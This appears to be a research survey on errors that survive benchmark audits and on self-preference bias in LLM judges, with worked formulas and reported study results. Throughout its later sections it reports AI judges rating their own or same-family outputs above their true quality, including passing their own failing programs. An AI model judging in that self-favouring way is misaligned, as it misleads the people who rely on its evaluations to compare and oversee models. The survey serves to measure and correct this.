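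These results do not rule out fluency bias in audits. A clumsily worded question can have a correct answer key, and reviewers who care only about the key should accept it. Reviewers may never have seen some of these questions, since Balepur and colleagues found no reported quality control for 23% of the 39 multiple-choice datasets they surveyed.

### How an audit can concentrate fluent errors

Suppose contributors draft 1,000 questions and 200 have wrong answer keys, half of them in fluent prose and half in clumsy prose. Reviewers remove 80% of the clumsy errors and 50% of the fluent ones, and keep every correct question. The last row of the table adds a second audit with the same removal rates.

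| Stage | Questions | Clumsy errors | Fluent errors | Error rate | Fluent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 20.0% | 50% |
| After one audit | 870 | 20 | 50 | 8.0% | 71% |
| After two audits | 829 | 4 | 25 | 3.5% | 86% |

Each audit makes the data better, and each leaves errors that are harder for the same kind of reviewer to see. The ratio of fluent to clumsy errors changes by a constant factor:

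ratio after = ratio before × (1 − catch rate for fluent errors) / (1 − catch rate for clumsy errors)

With these numbers the factor is 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. The estimate for the second audit is probably too optimistic, because errors that one reviewer missed are likely to be harder than average for the next to catch.

The 8.0% error rate does not reveal the bias, because reviewers who caught 65% of both kinds of error would also leave 70 errors among 870 questions. Only half of those errors would be fluent, but a re-audit that counts the remaining errors without classifying them would not show this difference.

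A re-audit by people with the same weakness would also undercount errors. Of the 70 remaining errors, they would find 16 clumsy ones and 25 fluent ones, so they would report an error rate of 4.7% instead of 8.0% and a fluent share of errors of 61% instead of 71%. Human re-audits such as the MMLU study may therefore underestimate the error rate, especially where the writing is most fluent.

Existing data can rarely show whether fluent errors are more likely to survive an audit, because few researchers record how well written the errors were before and after it. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic benchmarks, acknowledges that its labels do not necessarily show whether an error is factual or linguistic.

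Benchmarks can also have high error rates when they contain no prose that could mislead an auditor. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), human relabelling suggests that about 36% of the labels in the image benchmark ImageNet-Hard are wrong. The paper explains that builders who keep the examples that models fail also keep wrong labels. This explanation also applies to the difficulty screen for *Humanity's Last Exam*.

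### Questions that language models draft

Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so a larger share of their errors should be fluent. If 90% of the 200 wrong drafts were fluent instead of half, the same reviewers would leave 94 errors among 894 questions, a rate of 10.5% instead of 8.0%. But a model that produced fewer than about 149 wrong drafts per 1,000 would leave fewer errors than the original contributors did, although 96% of the remaining errors would be fluent.

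MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has additional wrong options written by language models. The judge in *BenchMarker* estimated that 22% of MMLU-Pro questions have a supposedly wrong option that is actually right, compared with 10% in MMLU. In one example of a fluent error, the question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is listed as "zero", and a model added "does not change" as a wrong option. Both options are clear and grammatical, and a reviewer has to compare their meanings to see that they are the same answer.

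Automatic rewriting carries a similar risk. Moore and Diana describe a trial in which a system built on GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts found the language acceptable in 18, but only 14 still tested the intended content, so at least four were acceptably worded but no longer tested that content.

Some evidence suggests that errors written by models look more natural than real ones. For *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators rated faulty programs written by students and by models imitating students. The models' programs scored higher for plausibility on average (4.27, against 3.78 for real ones), and annotators mistook 164 of 196 for human work. Plausible here meant resembling a single, recognisable misconception. Such an error might be easier to find than the scattered faults in real student code, so the result does not show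 that reviewers would miss more model-written errors.

For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents at work, five of its developers reviewed every record. They changed only five verdicts on whether a record was safe or unsafe. They also made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, so they were evidently reading with some care. The small number of changed verdicts could mean that the verdicts were accurate, or that the reviewers found the same things convincing as the system that produced them.

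Published error rates for generated exam questions have the same weakness. *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education*, a review of 71 studies, found rates from below 1% to 45%. Most of the studies relied on expert review rather than tests with learners, so if experts overlook well-written mistakes, some of the low rates are underestimates.

### Correct questions that read badly

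In the previous calculation, reviewers kept every correct question. Suppose that 400 of the 800 correct questions are awkward and reviewers reject 15% of those. The benchmark loses 60 correct questions, and its error rate rises from 8.0% to 8.6% because the same 70 errors are now among 810 questions. The benchmark could also lose coverage if awkward wording is more common in some subjects or among contributors writing in a second language.

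The "bad question clarity" category in Gema and colleagues' audit protocol includes poor grammar as well as missing information, so an ungrammatical question with one clear answer could count as an error. Deleting every question that breaks two *BenchMarker* rules would remove all of HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning.

Awkward wording is a defect when it changes a question's meaning. In AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, one prompt uses heavy slang to request a story about a South Asian "bird" who schemes her way up the corporate ladder. Truong and colleagues classed it as ambiguous because models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. Deleting the prompt would remove the ambiguity, but real users write in slang, which is a reason to include it in a safety benchmark. Some researchers defend poor grammar in benchmarks for the same reason, but Balepur and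 colleagues reply that benchmark builders should then add it deliberately and record which questions contain it.

### The missing experiment

The closest study to a direct test is *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, by the software company Atlassian, which concerns office documents. In the study, 903 office workers reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws: no plan for getting employees to use the new help site, and a measure of success based on website traffic instead of help requests. One group read a rough version and another read an AI-polished one. Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to report the first flaw and 15% less likely to report the second.

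This experiment is better evidence of fluency bias in reviewing than any of the re-audits, because the researchers planted the flaws and assigned the versions at random. However, the task was quite different from a benchmark audit, since the flaws were weaknesses in a plan rather than false statements, and the study used only one document. The polish also changed more than the grammar. Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, which implies that it was also longer. Since they read it more slowly, ease of reading is very unlikely to explain why they missed the flaws. A label saying "Early Draft" removed almost all of the effect, which suggests that reviewers had taken the polish as a sign that the work was finished. Managers and older employees showed little effect, so expert auditors might resist it too.

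A benchmark version would need questions whose answer keys a proof, a program or several independent solutions have put beyond doubt. Researchers would prepare each question and its rationale in four versions: correct and fluent, correct and awkward, wrong and fluent, and wrong and awkward. Other experts would confirm that the fluent and awkward wordings make the same claims and are both intelligible. Each reviewer would see only one version of a question, as Moore and Diana recommend for comparing repaired exam questions, and would work under the time limit and rules of a real audit.

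The correct versions are needed to interpret the rejection rates. Suppose reviewers reject 80% of awkward errors and 50% of fluent ones. If they also reject 30% of correct awkward questions and no correct fluent ones, they may be rejecting awkward writing whether or not it contains an error. If they reject no correct questions in either wording, they are missing errors in fluent prose that they would have caught in awkward prose.

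The experiment need not be large. If the judgements are independent, about 36 wrong questions in each wording would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% would take about 290 in each wording. Both numbers would rise if each reviewer judged many questions, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

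## How much do LLM judges favour their own outputs once quality is accounted for?

LLM judges favour their own outputs much less than their raw votes suggest. Some judges often choose their own answers because those answers are better, and others because they cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. After researchers account for both causes, some judges, including several strong ones, still clearly favour their own answers, while a few underrate them.

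### Votes and gold judgements

Counting how often a judge votes for its own answer can overstate or understate its self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Claude's answers first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of the competing answers, which was still higher than the other judges ranked it.

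*Beyond the Surface* corrects for quality with what it calls gold judgements, which are oracle labels decided by a vote of three outside models. Its DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is a subtraction:

DBG = share of pairs the judge awards to its own answers − share the gold judges award to them

In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct if anything undervalued its own responses. It awarded them 52.3% of the wins, while the gold judges awarded them 54.5%. Llama awarded them 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' verdicts would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased towards itself.

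On this measure, larger models appear less biased. Against the same Llama model, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. However, the score does not separate bias from incompetence. A judge that guesses at random will pick its own answer in about half the pairs. If its answers should win only 8% of pairs, guessing alone gives it a DBG score of 42 points.

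### Scores and human references

Subtraction can also mislead when judges give scores instead of votes, because some judges mark more harshly than others. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher out of eight. It probably marks all answers harshly, but its own less harshly than the rest.

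Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate harshness from self-preference with a regression. For one judge and one quality, such as completeness, the equation is:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The constant a reflects how high or low the judge scores in general, and β is how much its score rises with the human score. Self-preference is γ, the extra score the judge gives its own answers compared with an unrelated model's answers that have the same human score. λ is the corresponding extra for answers from other models in its family. Suppose a is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

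In one study, nine models wrote 5,364 responses, and three trained people rated each response on six qualities. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families. The effects were small, around 0.02 for the strongest models. But most scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a difference of 0.02 could decide a comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

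The coefficient γ includes anything that raises the judge's scores for its own answers but isn't reflected in the human scores. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, γ includes that difference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this by adding length to the equation, and the estimates hardly changed.

Imprecise human scores can also inflate γ. If people fail to notice that a strong model's answers are better, the credit its judge correctly gives them looks like favouritism. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but their average chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28, though this measure tends to be low when most ratings are alike. The main pattern held when the researchers replaced the human scores with ratings from LLM judges outside the families under test.

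### Pairs of equal quality

Human ratings are also expensive. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) spent $78 to score their 2,000 responses with two language models. They estimate that human raters would have charged $5,000–7,500.

In the study, 20 models answered 100 open-ended questions. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every response from 0 to 10 on five qualities. Two responses to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with their equals, seeing every pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues define self-preference as:

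P(chooses its own response in both orders) − P(chooses a target response in both orders)

The second term is a baseline from pairs in which the judge wrote neither response. The researchers designate one response in each pair as the target before the judge sees the pair.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured itself the most. It chose its own response in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself the least, choosing its own response in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three were close to neutral. The average score across all 20 was only +0.017.

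Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could recognise a response that was better by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models chose the better response at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured their own responses by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. LongCat-Flash-Chat was both the best at recognising quality (87%) and the most biased. Neither a model's ability to recognise quality nor the quality of its own writing predicted its fairness.

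A score near zero means little if a judge's choice changes when the order of the responses is swapped. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored −0.001, but it almost never chose the same response in both orders. Its own-response rate and its baseline were both 0.7%, so its votes depended almost entirely on position.

The baseline that Yang and colleagues use to cancel a judge's general preferences for style and length does not fully cancel them. A style preference largely averages out of the baseline because the designated target has the preferred style in only some pairs, but it remains in the first term if the judge's own responses always have that style.

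Suppose a judge always prefers bullet points to plain paragraphs. When both responses have bullet points, it picks one consistently, and it picks its own half the time. If all of its own responses have bullet points and half of the other models' responses do, it will choose its own in 75% of pairs:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The baseline is 50%, because the two responses are equally likely to be the target. The judge's score is therefore +0.25, although it would reward anyone's bullet points just as much. Its rankings still unfairly favour its own responses, but because of their style rather than their authorship.

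The equal pairs are also only approximately equal. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the responses, with an average difference of 0.54. In a sample the researchers chose to be difficult, three experts grouped responses by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. Two of the 20 judges, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, come from Google, which also makes Gemini 2.5 Pro, so family preference could have affected which responses counted as equal to theirs.

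### The judge's mistakes and other models' mistakes

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues turned to the pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse, using tasks with checkable answers. They measured how often judges still voted for themselves, and called this rate the harmful self-preference propensity. Roytburg and colleagues call it illegitimate self-preference, or ILSP. They show how it contributes to the gap between a judge's votes and the oracle's:

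Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, according to the oracle. LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the rate at which the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and ILSP is the rate when it is worse. The first product is therefore the share of pairs in which the judge votes for its own answer although it is worse, and the second is the share in which it does not vote for its own answer although it is better.

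Suppose Acc is 0.6, LSP is 0.9 and ILSP is 0.4. The judge votes for itself in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 of all pairs, although its answer is better in only 0.60. The bias is:

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

The 10-point gap understates the unearned credit, which is 16 points, because the judge also rejects some of its own better answers.

A judge with an ILSP of 40% votes for its own answer in 40% of the pairs where that answer is worse. This does not by itself show favouritism, because those pairs may be hard to judge. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replace the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question, and keep the opponent the same. If the judge votes for these substitutes 35% of the time, it favours its own answers by 5 percentage points. Because its own answer is worse in only 40% of all pairs, this excess adds just 2 points to its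 overall rate of self-votes. Another 14 points are also undeserved, but they come from poor judgement that would benefit any model's answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 37,448 pairs while reproducing four earlier studies. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This figure averages percentage reductions that differ between judges, so an individual judge can keep more or less than a tenth of its measured bias. Some reductions were above 100% because the judge favoured other models' losing answers over its own.

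The control reverses the pattern that *Beyond the Surface* found among the Qwen2.5 models. Roytburg and colleagues reused that paper's responses and oracle labels. The table shows the average probability that each model voted for a losing answer over one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Its own losing answers | Other models' losing answers | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
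| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model was practically guessing, which is enough to explain its DBG score of 41.7 points without favouritism. The largest model rejected nearly 90% of other models' losing answers but was about twice as likely to accept a losing answer of its own. Larger models were better judges overall and also showed more self-preference.

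The larger Qwen models kept an excess on some tasks with answer keys too. On MMLU, the excess rose from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion one, though the 19.3 is based on only 50 wrong answers because strong models make few mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B also had an excess on MMLU, of 23.3 points, but none on mathematics problems (−3.8).

A strong model could produce this excess without recognising or preferring its own text. If it reaches "B" both when answering and when judging, it will vote for "B" whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over three tasks with checkable answers, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, barely changed for Qwen2.5-32B (11.6 to 11.8), and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Repeating the same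 mistake therefore does not explain all of the excess, and something else in the response seems to matter.

Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported that judges show less harmful self-preference when they reason step by step before voting. With the control in place, the results were inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning lowered the excess from 10.3 to −4.8 points on MMLU but raised it from 9.4 to 18.9 points on mathematics.

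### Why the two studies can both be right

Yang and colleagues found statistically significant bias in 17 of 20 judges, while Roytburg and colleagues attribute most measured self-preference to poor judgement. These findings are compatible, partly because the two groups studied different kinds of pairs.

*Beyond the Surface* gives a simple model of a judge's vote:

P(judge chooses its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

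As in the arena equation, σ turns a number into a probability. The quality gap δ is positive if the judge's own answer is better, and b is the judge's bias toward its own answer. If b is 0.5, the bias raises the probability of a self-vote from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good, and from 4.7% to 7.6% when the judge's own answer is much worse (δ = −3). Yang and colleagues chose pairs with almost no quality gap, where a slight preference can decide the vote. Roytburg and colleagues chose pairs in which the judge's answer was worse, so a competent judge had a reason to vote against it.

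The studies also used mostly different judges, and their averages differ less than their headline claims. The positive and negative scores in Yang and colleagues' study nearly cancel out, so it does not show that judges in general favour their own outputs. Roytburg and colleagues do not deny that particular judges do.

Llama-3.3-70B, which appears in both studies, favoured other models' responses to open-ended questions (−0.151) but strongly favoured its own wrong answers on MMLU. A judge's bias score on one task may therefore not apply to another.

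### When the oracle is another model

Several of these measurements depend on labels from language models, which may be wrong or biased. *Beyond the Surface* checked its gold judgements against human ones on 100 pairs of responses from two Llama models. The gold judges and people agreed on only 74 of the pairs, but errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so the gold judges gave the larger model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%.

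That cancellation helps the DBG score, which compares totals, but not ILSP, which depends on knowing exactly which pairs the judge's answer lost. Suppose a judge always votes for the better answer, and its own answers are better in 60 of 100 pairs. An oracle that mislabels 20% of pairs at random will label 44 pairs as losses for the judge, of which 32 are real losses and 12 are wins. The judge votes for itself in those 12, so its ILSP appears to be 27% although it has made no mistakes.

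The substitute answers remove this error only if they come from equally strong models. If another model's answers are better in 40 of 100 pairs, the same oracle will label 56 of them as losses, including 8 that are really wins. The judge will vote for those 8, or 14% of the 56, and so will appear to favour its own answers by 13 percentage points when it has no self-preference. Label errors can therefore make stronger models look more biased, as the larger Qwen models do.

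The effect is probably smaller in Roytburg and colleagues' data, because the substitutes' win rates were close to the judges' own. Their three oracle models also agreed with each other fairly well, with kappas from 0.60 to 0.68, although agreement would not reveal a shared error.

Answer keys don't depend on a model's preferences, but some are wrong, as Gema and colleagues found in MMLU. A strong model gets few questions wrong, so faulty questions can make up a large part of its supposed mistakes. This may be one reason MMLU shows a larger excess than the mathematics and programming tasks. The comparison between responses with the same final answer guards against this, because a wrong key mislabels both in the same way.

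### One answer, several judges

Some researchers avoid the need for an oracle by having different judges evaluate the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* uses this method to measure family preference in four older families of open models. For each family's answers, it takes the support from that family's own judge and subtracts the average support from the other families' judges.

When the paper compared judges on the same answers, Qwen and Yi both favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts as a control for quality did not reduce the effect. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave different results. Qwen, the strongest family, had an apparent bias of 16 points, and Yi, the weakest, had almost none. Across the four families, these estimates had a correlation of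 0.95 with ability.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to image captions in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve models that accept both images and text wrote captions for 4,500 images, and each model scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers put every judge's average scores on a common scale to remove differences in harshness, then compared the 12 judges' scores for each model's captions. All 12 models scored their own captions more favourably than the average judge did.

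The strongest preference, from InternVL2.5-8B, was 3.02 standard deviations above the average, close to the maximum of about 3.3 that is possible with 12 judges. A standardised score measures how unusual a judge is, not how many points its preference adds, so even a small difference can look extreme if the other judges agree closely.

Ansari and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of self-preference in recent judges. They subtract the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank the other seven judges give that answer. The ranks in this table are calculated from the win rates and differences they report.

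| Judge | Average place it gives its own answer | Average place the other judges give it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

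All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. The differences are not fully comparable, because an answer cannot rise above first place. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 at 2.01, so its difference could not exceed 1.01. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers could rise much further, because the other judges placed them in the middle of the ranking, and it placed them near the top.

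The effect was only 0.53 to 0.62 places when the same models played doctors in conversations with a simulated patient. The original effect hardly changed (1.26 places) when the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality.

However, if the other seven judges overlook a real merit in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, this method counts the credit GPT-5.6 Sol gives itself for that merit as bias. Ansari and colleagues have asked doctors to assess the answers without knowing who wrote them, but that review is not complete.

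### Recent judges against people and programs

Some fairly recent judges also show self-preference when compared with human labels. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) calculates how much more a judge favours a model's responses than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's responses by 5.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7.6. However, judges do not always favour models from their own family. GPT-4o-mini marked down an older version of GPT-4 by 7.0 points.

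The evidence for self-preference is weaker where a program can establish the correct verdict. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores for AI agents' use of software tools with scores calculated by code. GPT-5.4 did not favour its own work overall, but on one measure, sequence accuracy, it overrated itself by 0.172, compared with at most 0.008 for any other model. A single exception among several measures could be chance, and the paper does not treat it as proof.

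*GAUGE* (2026) had two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, score agents that carry out tasks for users on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. With only two judges, this could mean that Claude favours its family, that GPT-5.5 marks Claude agents down, or both. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. A family preference can therefore distort scores without changing a ranking much, if the gaps between agents are large enough.

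*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its judges were more lenient towards models from their own families. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges graded medical answers against lists of specific criteria. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama judges showed no strong preference. The bias was smaller for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

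## Why do judges favour text that resembles their own?

Judges probably favour text like their own for several reasons at once. A judge may recognise its own text, favour familiar wording, share training with the model that wrote the text, or repeat a mistake it made when answering the same question. Each explanation has some evidence, but none accounts for all the results. Each also implies that a different change should remove the preference.

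| Explanation | What the judge responds to | What should remove the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Signs that it wrote the text | Disguising the author |
| Familiarity | Wording that it can easily predict | Comparing texts that are equally predictable |
| Shared training | Habits that it and the writer learned from the same data | Using a judge trained on other data |
| Shared mistakes | An error that it would make itself | Comparing texts that contain the same error |

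These causes can overlap. A model trained on another model's outputs will probably find them predictable, and may also mistake them for its own.

### Self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Recognition here means that a model picks out its own text more often than chance, and does not imply self-awareness.

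Researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

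The study had no ground-truth labels for quality, but the judges' votes are enough to show some bias. Suppose GPT-4 assigns an average probability of 0.6 to its own summaries being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 also assigns 0.6 to its own being better. If the two judges agreed about quality, these probabilities would add up to 1 instead of 1.2, so at least one judge overrates its own summaries. In the study, the sum was above 1 for every pair of judges.

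Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to pick out their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. This pattern also held when the researchers trained a model on one news collection and tested it on the other. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as choosing a summary by its length or number of vowels, fit the same linear relationship.

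In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to choose their own summary from any pair, whatever the question. In that case, the experiment would have created a new preference without explaining the original one. For individual articles, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

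Roytburg and colleagues object that early tests like this one did not compare self-votes with the true quality of the texts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* does make that comparison. Its judges decide whether a text meets specific criteria, and it divides two error rates:

ratio = P(pass | judge's own text fails the criterion) / P(pass | unrelated model's text fails the criterion)

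A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The researchers asked nine open models whether they had written each text, then calculated the ratio separately for texts the models claimed and texts they did not. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. The difference was much smaller on a test of following instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

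The programming result is the strongest evidence that recognition still matters once correctness is known, but it is a correlation. A program's apparent quality may make a judge more likely both to identify it as its own and to pass it.

### Familiar wording

The familiarity explanation doesn't require a judge to identify the author. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word), so its own text is usually easy for it to predict. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict:

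perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading everything before it. For example, "The meeting starts at noon" and "The meeting commences at midday" mean the same thing. If each word is one token and a model gives the words of the first sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the sentence has a perplexity of about 5.5, as if the model had been choosing among 5.5 equally likely words for each token. If "commences" has a probability of 0.01 and "midday" 0.02, and the other words keep theirs, the second sentence has a perplexity of about 13.8. A judge that favours low perplexity will therefore favour the first sentence.

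Wataoka and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena conversations. For each pair of responses, they calculated the difference in perplexity for the judge, then compared how often the judge and people chose each response. Four of the six judges responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the judges were about equally likely to choose a response whether or not they had written it. Judges could therefore favour their own responses because the text is familiar, without recognising it as theirs.

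The main gap is that Wataoka and colleagues could not test their explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study, because they could not obtain its perplexity values. When they read examples of GPT-4's bias, they found that the disputes often concerned how to answer, such as whether to state a premise first. They suggest that GPT-4 may reward responses that follow its own policies, which is a different explanation from predictable wording.

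Later results suggest that perplexity is a partial cause. In the rubric study, the researchers sorted texts into quarters by perplexity. Even in the most predictable quarter, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed programs as those of unrelated models. The ratio was only 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for following instructions. That quarter is a wide group, though, so a judge's own texts may still have been the most predictable in it.

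*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied how the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared answers in different languages. The difference in perplexity between answers accounted for only about 9–16% of the variation in the judge's preference (a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4). Even with that difference held constant, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. These results count against the stronger claim in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) that judges effectively treat the likelihood of each token as a measure of quality.

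### Shared training and shared mistakes

Developers often train a smaller model on text from a stronger one and then use the stronger model as a judge. The smaller model may have copied habits that the judge rewards, which can give it an advantage even though the judge never scores its own text. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem in the title of a 2025 paper, *Preference Leakage*.

Judges sometimes favour models from the same developer. In the rubric study, GPT-5 judged whether programs passed particular tests. It wrongly passed about 22% of the failures in programs by gpt-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. The two Claude judges were 1.6 to 1.7 times as likely to pass each other's failures as unrelated models' failures. On medical answers, however, the two Llama judges graded each other more harshly than they graded unrelated models. Models from one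 developer can share training data, methods and design, and comparisons between families do not show which of these matters.

A judge and the model that wrote the text may also share misunderstandings. When GPT-5 judged its own programs, it wrongly marked 128 of the 337 failed tests (38%) as passed. If it misread a problem while writing the program, it might well misread it again while judging. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference persists particularly on questions that the judge answers badly.

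Test difficulty does not explain all of GPT-5's errors as a judge. On tests that both its own programs and gpt-oss-120B's had failed, GPT-5 was still about seven times as likely to wrongly pass its own programs as gpt-oss-120B's. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may overlook only the reason its own program failed.

*Beyond the Surface* tested the effect of training data more directly by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations. When each model then compared its own answers with the other's, the two awarded themselves 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points more wins than the gold judges did. The developers' own versions, which had been trained on different data, awarded themselves 6.1 and 7.6 points more.

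The paper takes this as a way to reduce self-preference, but it may only make the bias harder to detect. Two models that learn the same habits may favour each other's text as much as their own. Comparing the two would then show little self-preference, while a third model with different training would lose unfairly to both. For the same reason, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that reserving one family of models for judging may not remove the bias, since different families' training data overlap.

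### Changing the text or the judge

If wording causes the preference, changing the wording should reduce it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced just two words with synonyms in answers to reading-comprehension questions. After the change, Mistral-Small-24B chose the correct alternative over its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. Kimi K2's rate rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. The judges also became worse at recognising their own answers.

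Replacing two words with synonyms should hardly change what an answer claims, so the result suggests that surface wording matters. It does not distinguish recognition from familiarity, because an unexpected synonym can both disguise the author and raise the perplexity. The judges still chose their own wrong answers about two-thirds of the time, though much of that may reflect poor judgement rather than self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this set-up with three other judges, two voted for their own wrong answers slightly less often than for those of other models. The third, Llama 4 Scout, favoured its own by 6.5 points.

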